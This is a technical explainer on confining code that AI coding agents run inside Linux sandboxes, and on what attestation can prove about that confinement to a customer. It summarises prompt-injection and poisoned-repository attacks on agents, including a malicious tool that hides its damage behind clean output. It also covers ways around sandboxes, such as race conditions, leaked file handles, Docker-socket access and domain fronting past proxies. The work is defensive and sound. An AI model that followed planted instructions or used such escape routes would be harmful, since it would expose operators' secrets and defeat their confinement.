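# Operating-system isolation for code run by AI agents, and what attestation can prove about it

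## What is being confined and what has to be proved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model proposes steps, such as editing a file or running a shell command, and ordinary software called the harness carries them out. The harness returns the output of each step to the model, which then proposes the next one, until the task ends. Coding agents spend much of this cycle writing and running programs. Operators often confine those programs in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to any file, network connection or other resource that a written policy does not grant.

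A sandbox protects the machine and the data on it. It does little for a customer or auditor who relies on the result but doesn't control the machine and knows only what its operator reports. Attestation gives such outsiders signed, checkable evidence about the state of a system. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a working draft with no standing as a standard, proposes a signed receipt for each decision about an agent's use of a tool, with optional fields for a hash of the policy in force and for whether a sandbox was active. How useful such a receipt is depends on whom the outsider has reason to doubt.

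### Why an agent's code counts as untrusted

Most software is reviewed before release, and a defender can read it before running it, but an agent's code may be written seconds before it runs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that a single task may install packages, run tests or execute freshly generated Python dozens of times a minute, with no human review. The operator therefore has to set a policy before the agent has decided what to run. Even consecutive steps can need different limits. For example, installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow should not keep it.

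Code run by an agent can be unsafe even when no attacker is involved. *LACUNA* (2026) assumes that an honest model is still an unreliable programmer, whose code may be wrong or may access a resource it shouldn't. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, accordingly classes the model as an "untrusted code generator".

Attackers add to the problem through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads. For a coding agent, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats repository files, command output and any configuration file that a contributor can edit as untrusted. Since the model reads all of it as one body of text, the harness has to treat every action the model proposes as an untrusted request. An agent that follows planted instructions becomes a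 confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its own legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. *Kairos* (2026) stresses that such an agent can do harm without exceeding the authority the sandbox grants.

Models vary widely in how readily they follow planted instructions. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) put insecure instructions into the code that ten open-weight models were completing, and 77% to 92% of the completions then contained weaknesses of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without the instructions. Frontier models resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who can plant text in many repositories gets many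 attempts.

A resistant model also gives no protection against malicious code that it never reads. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built 340 attacks by combining 85 malicious goals with four routes: text added to the task description, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned repository whose harmless-looking tests do the damage when the agent runs them. One of the tools checked a patch, as advertised, and then deleted a system file of group password hashes, but its output showed only the result of the check. Against an agent with no supervision, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. Because the adversary already has a foothold in these attacks, the figure does not estimate how often agents encounter such code, but it does show that running a project's tests can be enough to cause damage. Researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated a similar danger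 in agents asked only to review an untrusted open-source library.

Coding agents commonly run commands with the same permissions as the user who started them, so the damage can be large. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* mentions login keys, access tokens and shell startup files among the things within reach. Limits have to be enforced below the harness because, as the same guidance explains, the harness can inspect a command before launching it but can't see or control what another program started by that command does.

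### The kernel and the trusted computing base

A running program is a process. The machine it runs on, together with its operating system, is the host. A process can compute freely in its own memory, but to open a file, contact a server or start another program it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel either carries out the request or refuses it. Every program that the agent's command starts, however indirectly, depends on the same kernel, so the kernel is the natural place to impose limits. It can use namespaces to give a group of processes a reduced view of the machine, or filters to refuse particular requests.

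Sandbox software translates the operator's policy file into kernel settings for a particular process. The kernel enforces those settings and does not normally read the file itself. If the translation contains a mistake, or a launch command skips it, the process can run without restrictions that the policy file still lists.

Any claim that a sandbox confined its code depends on a set of components that must all behave correctly, called the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. They often include components outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes, for example, runs coding agents in small virtual machines and has a proxy on the host handle authentication with outside services, so that the credentials stay out of the virtual machine. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a flaw that Docker patched on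 November 30, 2026 could let a change to a third-party agent kit send those credentials to destinations the developer had never approved. The code did not need to escape from its virtual machine, because the flaw was in a component outside it that the security claim also depended on.

### A test run on a rented host

Suppose a software company, the customer, pays an operator to have a coding agent repair a bug. The agent works on a host that the operator runs and rents out. It edits the project's files in the directory /work and then runs the project's test suite, which pulls in packages written by strangers. The sandbox policy lets the test process and everything it starts write only to /work and connect only to a package mirror, a server that holds copies of public software packages.

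At the end, the customer receives a patch, the test results and the operator's assurance that the limits held. The customer has reason to want more, because the source code is confidential and a poisoned package could try to send it elsewhere. The package could also alter files outside /work that a later job on the same host would use. The customer cannot log in to the host to check, so any evidence has to come from the host itself or from part of it.

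### Hashes, signatures and the roles in attestation

The evidence uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If *P* is the policy file and *H* the hash function, *H*(*P*) identifies the exact bytes of *P*. It does not show whether the policy is a good one, because even a policy that permits everything has a valid hash.

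A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature *s* over a message *m*, and anyone with the matching public key can check that *s* belongs to *m*. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. If *m* is "this test run used the policy with hash *H*(*P*)", the customer learns that the key's holder asserted this and that nobody has altered the assertion since, but not whether it is true.

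*RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for the parties. The table applies it to the test run.

| Term | Meaning | In the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The operator's host, or a protected part of it |
| Verifier | The party that appraises the evidence | The customer's checking software, or a third party the customer trusts |
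| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The customer, who accepts or rejects the patch |
| Reference value | A known-good value for comparison with the evidence | The hash of the agreed policy; hashes of the kernel and sandbox software the customer accepts |

An attester has two parts. The target environment is what the evidence describes, and the attesting environment collects the facts and signs them. Many of those facts are measurements, which are hashes of code or configuration that the attesting environment takes before the code runs and records where later software cannot rewrite them. Birkholz and colleagues require enough isolation between the two parts that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. They allow anything from ordinary separation between processes to specialised hardware that resists physical attack. In the simplest version of the test run, the attesting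 environment is just another program on the operator's host, so the operator can replace it at will, even if it is well isolated from the tests.

### Three adversaries

Engineers design sandboxes to defend against the code inside them, which in the example is a poisoned package that runs as part of the tests. The package can make any system call, and it succeeds if it writes outside /work or reaches a server other than the mirror. A correctly configured sandbox on a sound kernel prevents both. Much of the research on agent sandboxes considers only this adversary, by explicit assumption. Joos and Pradel trust the kernel and the installed system tools. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel and the sandbox's supervising process, and exclude kernel flaws and privileged local attackers. *Kairos* assumes that the attacker cannot reach the operator, the policy or the host. These assumptions are sensible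 for developers protecting their own machines, but the customer in the example has no grounds for making any of them.

A careless operator wants the limits to hold but makes a mistake. The launch command may point to an old policy file, or the host's kernel may lack a feature that the policy needs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four widely used open-source agents and found that several protections failed against attackers of modest ability, and that running the agents securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Sometimes the fault lies in the tool. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a coding agent that, at execution time, did not enforce a restriction its operator had configured. In such cases the operator can sign in good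 faith a record that names the strict policy, and the customer will be misled.

A customer whose host is dishonest or compromised faces an adversary who controls the kernel. This may be an operator who cuts corners and lies about it, or an intruder who has taken over an honest operator's machine. The adversary can run the tests without a sandbox, copy the source code from disk, and write a false log. If the signing key sits in ordinary storage on the host, the adversary can also sign that log, and it will pass every signature check. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who compromises the attester or its key can forge evidence.

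A sandbox that stops the poisoned package may not stop the careless operator or the dishonest host, because the kernel checks requests from the sandboxed process but nothing in the sandbox checks the kernel or the person who configures it. A filter that blocks every forbidden connection from the test suite can't stop an operator from reading /work from outside the sandbox, and it can't enforce a rule that the operator forgot to load. To catch the careless operator, someone has to compare the effective restrictions with the written policy. To catch the dishonest host, the customer needs evidence signed with a key that the host's own software cannot reach. One adversary can also become another. If the poisoned package exploits a flaw in the kernel and takes control of it, the host is compromised, and anything it signs afterwards is suspect.

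### Four questions about the test run

A signed hash can establish which policy the record refers to, provided that the customer has the policy file and can recompute the hash.

The evidence must show that the kernel applied that policy to the process that ran the tests. A busy host runs hundreds of processes, and a sandbox around one of them does not confine the rest. If the evidence is not bound to the right process, Birkholz and colleagues warn, a verifier may accept facts that the attester collected from a different and more trustworthy environment. A record that the policy permitted an action is not sufficient either, since Farley states that an "allow" receipt is not evidence that the tool ran.

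Someone has to judge whether the policy was adequate by reading it with the task in mind, because cryptography can't establish that. The example policy has at least one hole. NVIDIA treats network limits and a ban on writing outside the workspace as mandatory, and the example policy's two rules cover both. But NVIDIA also requires the sandbox to block changes to the agent's own configuration files wherever they are, because programs named in those files often run outside the sandbox. If the project keeps such a file in /work, the poisoned package can rewrite it without breaking either rule. Someone also has to check whether the mirror accepts uploads, because if it does, the package can send the source code there.

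The customer needs evidence that the restrictions held for the whole test run, from before the first test starts until the last process the tests spawned has exited. Evidence describes a single moment, and a run may last twenty minutes. A verifier can rule out old evidence by sending the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number to include in the signed evidence. But this shows only that the attester signed the evidence after the nonce was sent, and it may have collected the facts well before that. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the system's state may also change immediately after the attester produces its evidence. Some changes are legitimate. For example, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built can tighten its rules partway through a run, such as by withdrawing network access once installation is over.

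## How Linux namespaces confine a process

A program reaches nearly everything outside its own memory by name. It opens a file by its path, signals another process by its number, and contacts a server through an address and a network interface. The kernel looks up each of these names, and a namespace gives a group of processes its own set of names. The Linux manual's overview page, *namespaces(7)*, describes processes inside a namespace as appearing to have their own isolated instance of a resource that the whole machine shares. If no path in the set leads to the operator's private key, a process has no way to request the key.

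Every process belongs to one namespace of each type. The namespaces that exist when the machine boots are called the initial namespaces. A new process joins its parent's namespaces unless its creator asks for new ones, so any program that a test suite starts, even indirectly, begins in the suite's namespaces by default.

Unix had an early form of this confinement before Linux existed. The chroot call, added in 1979, changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file tree. It affects only file paths, and a process with root privileges can get out. Linux added its first namespace type, for mounted filesystems, in version 2.4.19 in 2002, and its newest, for clocks, in 2020. Container software such as Docker combines several namespace types with other kernel features.

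### The eight types

| Namespace | What the process sees | What it can no longer name |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | Its own list of mounted filesystems, and so its own tree of files | Files that the tree leaves out |
| Process ID (PID) | The processes in its own namespace, numbered from 1 | Processes outside, so it cannot signal them |
| Network | Its own interfaces, routes, firewall rules and port numbers | The host's interfaces and the services that listen on them |
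| User | Its own user and group numbers, with its own administrator powers | Host users whom the mapping leaves out |
| IPC (inter-process communication) | Its own message queues and shared-memory objects | The same kinds of object in other namespaces |
| Hostname (UTS) | Its own host name and domain name | The name set on the host |
| Cgroup | Its own resource-control group as the top of the hierarchy | The names of the groups above it |
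| Time | Shifted values for the clocks that count from boot | The host's real uptime |

According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new mount namespace starts with a copy of its creator's list of mounts, so the process sees the same files as before until someone changes the list.

PID namespaces form a tree, and a process can see down the tree but not up it, so a process on the host can see and signal processes in the sandbox, but not the reverse. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, if process number 1 in the namespace exits, the kernel kills every other process there, so a background program that a poisoned package leaves behind cannot keep running after the sandbox's first process exits. This also helps with deciding when a test run has ended.

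Network namespaces divide up hardware as well as names. A physical network device can be in only one network namespace at a time, according to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*. Traffic can pass between two namespaces through a veth pair, a virtual cable with one end in each.

The remaining types cover smaller gaps. IPC namespaces isolate objects that a mount namespace does not hide, because, according to the Linux man page *ipc_namespaces(7)*, those objects are identified by something other than file paths. A cgroup, or control group, is a set of processes whose memory and processor time the kernel meters and limits. The cgroup namespace sets no limits, but it can help protect them. *cgroup_namespaces(7)* describes a process running under the same user ID that owns the parent cgroup, which could raise the parent's limits if it could reach that cgroup's files. With suitable mounts,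 the namespace puts those files out of reach. Time namespaces shift only two clocks, which count from a fixed point in the past. *time_namespaces(7)* says that the kernel's developers left the calendar clock alone because of the complexity and overhead, so sandboxed code still reads the host's real date.

### Creating and joining namespaces

Three system calls control namespace membership. The clone call starts a new process and can place it in new namespaces, with one flag for each type. The unshare call moves the calling process into new namespaces, and setns moves it into an existing one. Administrators use setns to enter a running sandbox and inspect it.

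PID namespaces are an exception because unshare and setns leave the caller in its original PID namespace and place only its later children in the other one. Moving the caller would change its process number while it ran, which would break many programs. Time namespaces work similarly when a process creates one with unshare, so the creator can set the clocks before any process enters.

Creating most types of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. This is one of the capabilities, the separate units into which Linux divides the powers of root, the all-powerful administrator account, and it covers a wide range of administrative work. The restriction matters because some programs run with root's powers no matter who starts them. A user who could rearrange the file tree and then start such a program might get it to accept a forged password file.

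Unlike the other types, user namespaces have required no special privilege to create since Linux 3.8, released in 2013. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* explains that the creator holds every capability inside the new namespace, which is enough to create the other types. If a launcher requests a user namespace and other types in one call, the kernel creates the user namespace first, so an ordinary user can build a whole sandbox in one step.

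### How a user namespace maps root to an ordinary user

The apparent root user inside a user namespace has an ordinary identity on the host. The link between the two is a file, /proc/*pid*/uid_map, where *pid* is the number of a process in the namespace. Each line holds three numbers: the first user number inside (*a*), the first user number outside (*b*), and the length of the range (*n*). A user number *x* inside the namespace, with *a* ≤ *x* < *a* + *n*, then corresponds to the outside number

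*b* + (*x* − *a*).

The line "0 1000 1" maps a single user, so that number 0 inside the namespace, which always means root, corresponds to number 1000 outside. A second file maps groups the same way. Each file can be written only once, so the mapping cannot change later. A launcher without privileges on the host can map only its own user number, so it cannot act as another user. It must also disable the call that changes a process's group memberships, because some files give a group less access than everyone else, and a process could gain access by leaving that group.

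When the process opens a file, the kernel translates the process's user number back to the host's numbering and checks permissions against that. The apparent root user gets the access of host user 1000. Its capabilities let it override a file's permissions only if the file's owner and group are both mapped. The host's real root is unmapped, so they can't override permissions on its files. Files that belong to unmapped users appear to belong to user 65534, a placeholder. A program that normally runs with root's powers starts without them if its owner is unmapped. The kernel also refuses operations that affect the whole machine, such as loading code into the kernel, setting the calendar clock or creating a device.

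The mapping does not protect files that user 1000 owns. If the operator launches the tests from an account that keeps a private login key in its home directory, the apparent root user owns that key on the host and can read it unless the mount namespace hides it.

### Building the sandbox for the test run

Suppose the launcher runs as host user 1000. The policy from the running example allows writes only to /work and connections only to the package mirror. The launcher can enforce the file rules as follows.

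1. The launcher calls clone with the flags for new user, mount, PID, network, IPC and hostname namespaces. The child process becomes number 1 in its PID namespace and waits for the launcher's signal.
2. The launcher writes "0 1000 1" to the child's user map, writes the matching group map, and signals the child to continue.
3. The child marks every mount in its copied list as private. Without this step, a disk that the host mounts later could appear inside the sandbox, because by default many systems pass new mounts on to other namespaces.
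4. The child creates an empty in-memory filesystem to serve as the new root. Into it the child attaches the directories that hold system programs and libraries, read-only, and /work, writable. It uses bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a second place in the tree. It then makes the new root itself read-only.
5. The child mounts a fresh /proc, the directory through which the kernel publishes information about processes. An old /proc would go on listing the host's processes, because its contents depend on the namespace of the process that mounted it.
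6. The child calls pivot_root, which makes the new tree the root, and then detaches the old tree.
7. The child creates another user namespace and another mount namespace inside the ones it has, and starts the test suite there as an ordinary user.

A new network namespace has no internet access by default, because it starts with only a loopback interface, which connects a machine to itself.

The final step protects the read-only settings. A process that still holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN over the mount namespace could make a read-only mount writable again. Host file permissions would still protect system directories, which user 1000 does not own, but not a shared package cache that user 1000 owns. A poisoned package could alter that cache and reach the next customer's job. When the child creates the inner mount namespace under a different user namespace, the kernel treats the inner mount namespace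 as less privileged. According to the Linux man-pages, inherited read-only settings then become locked, and the code inside cannot remove inherited mounts one at a time.

If the poisoned package now tries to open /home/ops/.ssh/id_ed25519, a typical location for a login key, the kernel returns a "no such file" error. The same call from the same user outside the sandbox would succeed. The package can still create a network socket, since a socket is only an endpoint, but connecting it to an internet address fails with a "network unreachable" error. If the package tries to stop a host process by its number, the call either fails because no process in the sandbox has that number, or targets the sandbox process that does. Writes to /work succeed because the policy allows them.

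So far the sandbox is stricter than the policy, because the tests can't reach the mirror. The operator could connect the sandbox to the host with a veth pair and use firewall rules on the host to block every destination except the mirror. The operator could instead mount a socket file, which lets programs on the same machine exchange data through a path in the file tree. A network namespace isolates local sockets only if they have no path, so the tests can use the file to reach a proxy on the host that forwards requests only to the mirror. Both designs enforce the "only the mirror" rule outside the sandbox, so a customer who relies on that rule has to include the firewall or proxy in the trusted computing base.

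A launcher could instead keep the host's file tree and cover individual secrets. In an example from the Linux man-pages, an administrator hides the file of password hashes by mounting an empty device over it. Code in a less privileged namespace cannot unmount the device. But a process on the host can rename or delete the file in a namespace where nothing covers it, and the kernel then removes the mount. Many programs update a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, so a routine password change on the host could expose the new version inside the sandbox. This approach also exposes every secret that nobody thought to list. If someone forgets a directory when building a fresh root, the directory is missing from the sandbox, and failing tests reveal the mistake.

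### What /proc shows about membership

The directory /proc/*pid*/ns contains a link for each namespace the process belongs to. The network link might read net:[4026532008], where the number identifies the namespace on that running kernel. Two processes share a namespace if the number and the device recorded with it both match. Reading another process's links requires permission to inspect that process.

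A namespace identifier that matches the host's can disprove a claim of isolation. If the tests and the host's first process have the same network identifier, the tests are on the host's network, whatever is written in the policy file. A different identifier shows only that another namespace exists. If the launcher stopped after step 2, the tests would have a new mount identifier but could still see all the host's files. Similarly, code in a network namespace with its own identifier can contact any server on the internet if a veth pair links it to an unrestricted connection. A signed record can therefore list six new identifiers even when the tests' files and traffic are barely confined.

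Other files under /proc describe what the namespaces contain. The mountinfo file lists each mount that the process sees, with its read-only setting and a tag if new mounts from elsewhere could propagate into it. The user map shows which host users correspond to the users that the process sees, and /proc/*pid*/net holds details of the network. An inspector can compare all of these with the policy, but the user map can differ depending on where it is read. Linux man-pages warn that processes in different user namespaces may see different numbers in the same map, because the kernel expresses the outside user IDs relative to the reader's namespace. An inspection tool inside the sandbox may therefore report a different mapping from one on the host.

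A process keeps its PID namespace for life, but with the right capabilities it can move to a different mount or network namespace. A reading taken just before the tests start therefore shows only which namespaces they started in, and the inspector needs another reason to believe they stayed there.

### What namespaces leave open

Even correctly built namespaces don't restrict which system calls the tests can make. They change what the names in a request refer to, but the kernel still processes the request. Operators add filters to restrict requests, such as seccomp for system calls and Landlock for file access. Namespaces also don't limit how much memory the tests use. A runaway test can starve every other job on the host of memory unless the operator puts it in a control group with a limit. And because the sandbox shares the host's kernel, a package that exploits a flaw to take over the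 kernel also controls every namespace.

Hiding a name does not remove access that a process already has. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a numbered handle, which the program can then use without the path. Child processes normally inherit open handles. If the launcher opened a credentials file and left it open, the tests can read the file even though no path leads to it. An open handle to a host directory is worse, since the tests can use it to open the files below that directory. Environment variables, which programs often use to pass access tokens, also cross into the sandbox unless the launcher clears them.

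A socket mounted into a container can give code inside it access to the host. Docker's background service accepts commands through a socket file, which operators sometimes mount into a container so that a build can start other containers. Code that can write to this file can make the service, which usually runs as the host's root user, start a container with the host's whole disk attached. The namespaces don't block the request because it goes through a file in the container's own file tree.

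### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Because any user can create a user namespace, a developer can sandbox a coding agent without an administrator's help. The program that sets up the sandbox also doesn't need to start with real root powers, so a mistake in it does less damage. But the same feature lets every user on the machine reach kernel code for mounting filesystems and configuring networks, which previously only root could reach. Its developers had long been able to assume that any caller already controlled the machine.

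Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* states that attackers have repeatedly used user namespaces to exploit kernel vulnerabilities. A process that appears to be root inside a namespace still has only the real user's access to host resources, but bugs in the additional kernel code it can reach can turn apparent root into real root.

Ubuntu, Debian and some other distributions have long carried a patch that can switch the feature off for the whole machine. Ubuntu regards that switch as an emergency measure because it breaks desktop environments and container software. The standard kernel also lets an administrator limit how many user namespaces each user may create, but this limit is nearly as blunt because it doesn't distinguish between programs.

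Ubuntu now restricts user namespaces program by program, using a mechanism it introduced in release 23.10 and turned on by default in 24.04. The mechanism relies on AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies a profile of permitted actions to each program. A program without a profile gets a default one that denies it capabilities inside a user namespace, according to a message from Georgia Garcia that Johansen (2024) quotes in *Linux*, a thread on a security mailing list. The program can still create the namespace but cannot mount anything or set up a network inside it, so a sandbox launcher fails partway through.

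The restriction also breaks programs that have a legitimate use for user namespaces. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, an entry in Ubuntu's bug tracker, records that applications inside and outside Ubuntu's software archive stopped working, and that developers searched the archive for programs that needed AppArmor profiles. The restriction was still causing problems when jooojub (2026), in *Fixing AppArmor Unprivileged User Namespace Restriction on Ubuntu 24.04*, described how it blocks BitBake, which builds Linux systems and relies on user namespaces to isolate those builds.

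This approach is awkward for agent sandboxes. A coding agent needs a launcher that can start any program, since nobody knows in advance which programs the agent will run. Bubblewrap, which comes with Ubuntu's desktop edition, is a general-purpose launcher that starts any command in new namespaces. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that Ubuntu planned no profile for it in 24.04 because it can run any program. Exempting bubblewrap would have let anyone who could start it, including an attacker, avoid the restrictions.

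Ubuntu acknowledges that its restriction is incomplete. Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways around it, some of which relied on installed programs whose profiles were too permissive. Ubuntu does not count these as vulnerabilities, because a bypass gives an attacker only what most distributions allow by default. It recommends tighter settings and removing broad profiles, and argues that imperfect protection is better than none. That argument is reasonable for a desktop, where the restriction may stop an attacker who has taken over a program with a narrow profile. It is weaker for a host that runs an agent's commands outside any sandbox, because those commands have time to search for a program with a permissive profile.

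An inspector also can't tell from the kernel version whether a host lets ordinary users build these sandboxes. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, notes that the AppArmor package turns the restriction on, so older Ubuntu releases are unaffected even when they run the same kernel. According to Ubuntu's guidance, LXD, a container manager, also disables the restriction while LXD is running.

The operator in the running example controls the host and can use an AppArmor profile to grant the permission to the launcher but not to the tests. Before step 7, the launcher can lower the limit on user namespaces inside the sandbox to one, which the inner namespace then uses up. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel counts each new namespace against the limits of all the namespaces above it, so the tests can't escape the limit by nesting namespaces. The poisoned package therefore can't gain new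 capabilities by creating its own user namespace, but it can still make every system call that an ordinary user can.

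## The kernel filters that complete an agent sandbox

Launchers add restrictions on the system calls and resources that namespaces leave open. The launcher's child process applies capability limits, the no_new_privs flag, seccomp filters and Landlock rules to itself just before it starts the test suite, and every program that the suite starts inherits them. Control groups are managed from outside the process, and the operator can adjust them while the tests run.

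### Capabilities and the no_new_privs flag

Linux has about forty capabilities, and each process has a set of them that it may currently use. When a process requests a privileged operation, such as reconfiguring a network interface, the kernel checks that set for the matching capability. If the capability is missing, the call fails with a "not permitted" error.

A process can give up a capability, but starting another program may bring it back. Programs such as sudo are marked set-user-ID, so they run with their owner's powers, usually root's. Linux can also attach capabilities to a program file. To keep a capability from coming back in these ways, a launcher removes it from the process's bounding set, which limits what any later program can gain. The process can't add it back to that set. It could still get all capabilities inside a new user namespace, unless the launcher has blocked it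 from creating one.

Once a process sets the no_new_privs flag, the kernel ignores set-user-ID bits and file capabilities on any program that the process or its descendants start. Even root cannot clear the flag. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* describes SHADI, a launcher for agent processes that sets the flag to stop them from gaining privileges through set-user-ID programs.

A process without administrator powers in its user namespace must also set the flag before installing a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. Otherwise a user could install a seccomp filter that blocks certain calls but reports that they succeeded, and then start a set-user-ID program. If the program tried to give up its root powers, the call would appear to succeed and the program would continue running as root.

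### Seccomp filters on system calls

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. It receives the call's number, the processor's calling convention, the address of the calling instruction and up to six argument values. It returns an action for the kernel to take, such as carrying out the call, returning an error, killing the process, or holding the call and notifying another process. A filter for the test run might refuse calls that mount filesystems, inspect other processes or load programs into the kernel. The package can then reach less kernel code, so it has fewer kernel flaws to exploit.

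Filters can't be removed. A process can add more, but the kernel runs them all and applies the most restrictive result. So if the tests need a system call that they block, the operator has to restart the tests under a new filter.

Filters are easy to get wrong. On an Intel-compatible processor, system call number 11 releases memory in the 64-bit convention but starts a program in the 32-bit one, so a filter that checks only the number may allow the wrong operation. Programs can also use an interface called io_uring to queue file and network operations in memory shared with the kernel. The kernel doesn't run the filter on each queued operation, so a filter meant to stop these operations has to block io_uring as well.

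### Arguments held in memory

A filter can check arguments that are plain numbers, but not file paths or network addresses. For those, the process passes only the location in its memory where the path or address is stored, and the filter cannot read what is there.

Even if a filter could read the path from memory, the check would not be reliable. Suppose one thread of the poisoned package asks to open a file, and the memory holds the path /work/results.txt. A checker reads the path and approves it. Before the kernel reads the same memory to carry out the request, a second thread replaces the path with that of the operator's login key, and the kernel opens the key. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

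The limitation also affects filters meant to block new user namespaces. The older clone call passes its namespace flags as a plain number, so a filter can check them and refuse the request. The newer clone3 call puts the flags in memory, where the filter can't read them. A common workaround is to make clone3 fail as if the kernel didn't have it, so that standard libraries fall back to clone.

A supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, can handle these cases. When a filter returns the "notify" action, the kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the supervisor a description of the call. The supervisor can read the caller's memory and reply with an error, a result of its own, or permission to continue. Permission to continue brings back the race because the kernel then reads the memory again, as Wang and Zheng point out.

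Sandlock, the sandbox that they built, avoids the race on network connections by making the connection itself:

1. The test process calls connect, and the kernel holds the call.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the process's memory once, and confirms that the caller is still waiting.
3. The supervisor compares its copy with the list of allowed destinations.
4. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor duplicates the process's socket and connects it using its own copy of the address. The original call never runs.

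A second thread can still change the address in memory, but nothing reads it again.

This method doesn't work for starting a program, since the new program has to replace the calling process. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could alter the caller's memory, reads the arguments, and then lets the call continue. If the host doesn't permit the freezing, Sandlock refuses the call. Wang and Zheng use the arguments to notice when a task enters a new phase, such as when the test runner starts, so that the operator's code can then tighten the rules. They don't rely on program names for containment, because malicious code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

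### Landlock rules for files and ports

Landlock avoids the path problem by checking access later, once the kernel has found the file that a path refers to. The launcher creates a ruleset listing the kinds of access to restrict, such as reading, writing and connecting to TCP ports. It then adds grants, such as permission to write beneath /work. When a process tries to open a file for writing, the kernel looks for a grant on the file or any directory above it, and returns a "permission denied" error if it finds none. Because the kernel checks the file it is about to open, a process can't bypass the check by changing the path in memory.

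An ordinary user can apply Landlock rules without creating a namespace. Once the rules are applied, a process can't remove them, but it can add more rulesets, and every ruleset must then allow a request. Files that the process opened beforehand remain usable, so a launcher has to close any that the agent's code shouldn't have.

A ruleset restricts only the kinds of access it lists, and the available kinds depend on the kernel version. Linux 5.13 added file rules, 6.7 added TCP port rules, and 6.12 added limits on signals and on one kind of local socket. On an older kernel, a launcher can either drop the unsupported rules or refuse to start, as Sandlock does on kernels before 6.12.

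Landlock can't grant access to a directory while excluding something inside it. AGNTCY warns that on Linux, denying /etc/hosts does not hide the file while /etc is allowed. In the test run, a grant to write beneath /work also covers any agent configuration file stored there. The launcher could grant each subdirectory separately, but mounting the configuration file read-only is simpler.

The network rules are even coarser, because they match port numbers and ignore the destination. A rule that allows port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, allows connections to any server on that port. Wang and Zheng add that Landlock does not cover UDP, a common internet protocol, so another mechanism has to block it.

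### Control groups

To limit the resources the tests use, the operator creates a control group, which appears as a directory in a special filesystem. The operator then writes limits into the directory's files and puts the launcher in the group. Every process the tests start joins the same group.

The file memory.max sets a control group's memory limit in bytes. When the group reaches it, the kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group. Once the group holds as many processes as pids.max allows, attempts to create another fail. A group that has used all the processor time cpu.max allows in one period waits until the next period begins.

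The operator can change any of these limits during the run by writing a new number to its file, or can move the processes to a different group. A record of the limits at launch therefore doesn't show which limits applied later in the run. The tests can't change the limits as long as those files are missing from their file tree or read-only.

Sandlock doesn't use control groups because ordinary users often can't create them. Instead, its supervisor counts new processes and adds up the memory a program requests. It terminates the program if the memory total exceeds the limit. This total includes memory the program never uses and omits some that it does use, such as growth of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider this method adequate for buggy code but say control groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

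### Why a proxy variable is not enforcement

The running example's network rule names a host (the package mirror), but a Landlock port rule can't specify a host. A proxy can filter by host name because it receives each connection request and compares the requested name with a list.

Many programs find the proxy through environment variables such as HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY. A program can ignore these variables, and the kernel does not enforce them. Package installers usually use them, but a poisoned package can delete them or open its own connection. A check inside the language interpreter has the same weakness. SHADI's Python runner can load a hook that blocks connections outside a list, but AGNTCY calls the hook best-effort and notes that the operating system does not enforce it.

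The operator enforces use of the proxy by removing every other network route. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox whose only route to the internet is a socket file that leads to a proxy outside it. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace with no outside connection, and a small relay passes traffic from a local port to the socket. Programs use the proxy variables to find that port, and a program that ignores them can't connect. According to Anthropic's documentation, most database drivers and plain ssh fail for this reason, even when the destination is on the allowed list.

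Landlock is a weak substitute for the network namespace here. If a launcher uses a port rule to let the tests reach a proxy on local port 8080, the rule also allows connections to port 8080 on any other machine. An attacker who runs a server on that port can receive the data without it going through the proxy.

Even when the tests can't avoid the proxy, it receives only a host name from the client for an encrypted connection, then passes along data it cannot read. Anthropic warns that malicious code may exploit this through domain fronting, giving the proxy the name of an allowed host while requesting a different one inside the encrypted connection. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the sandboxed programs must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read everything they send.

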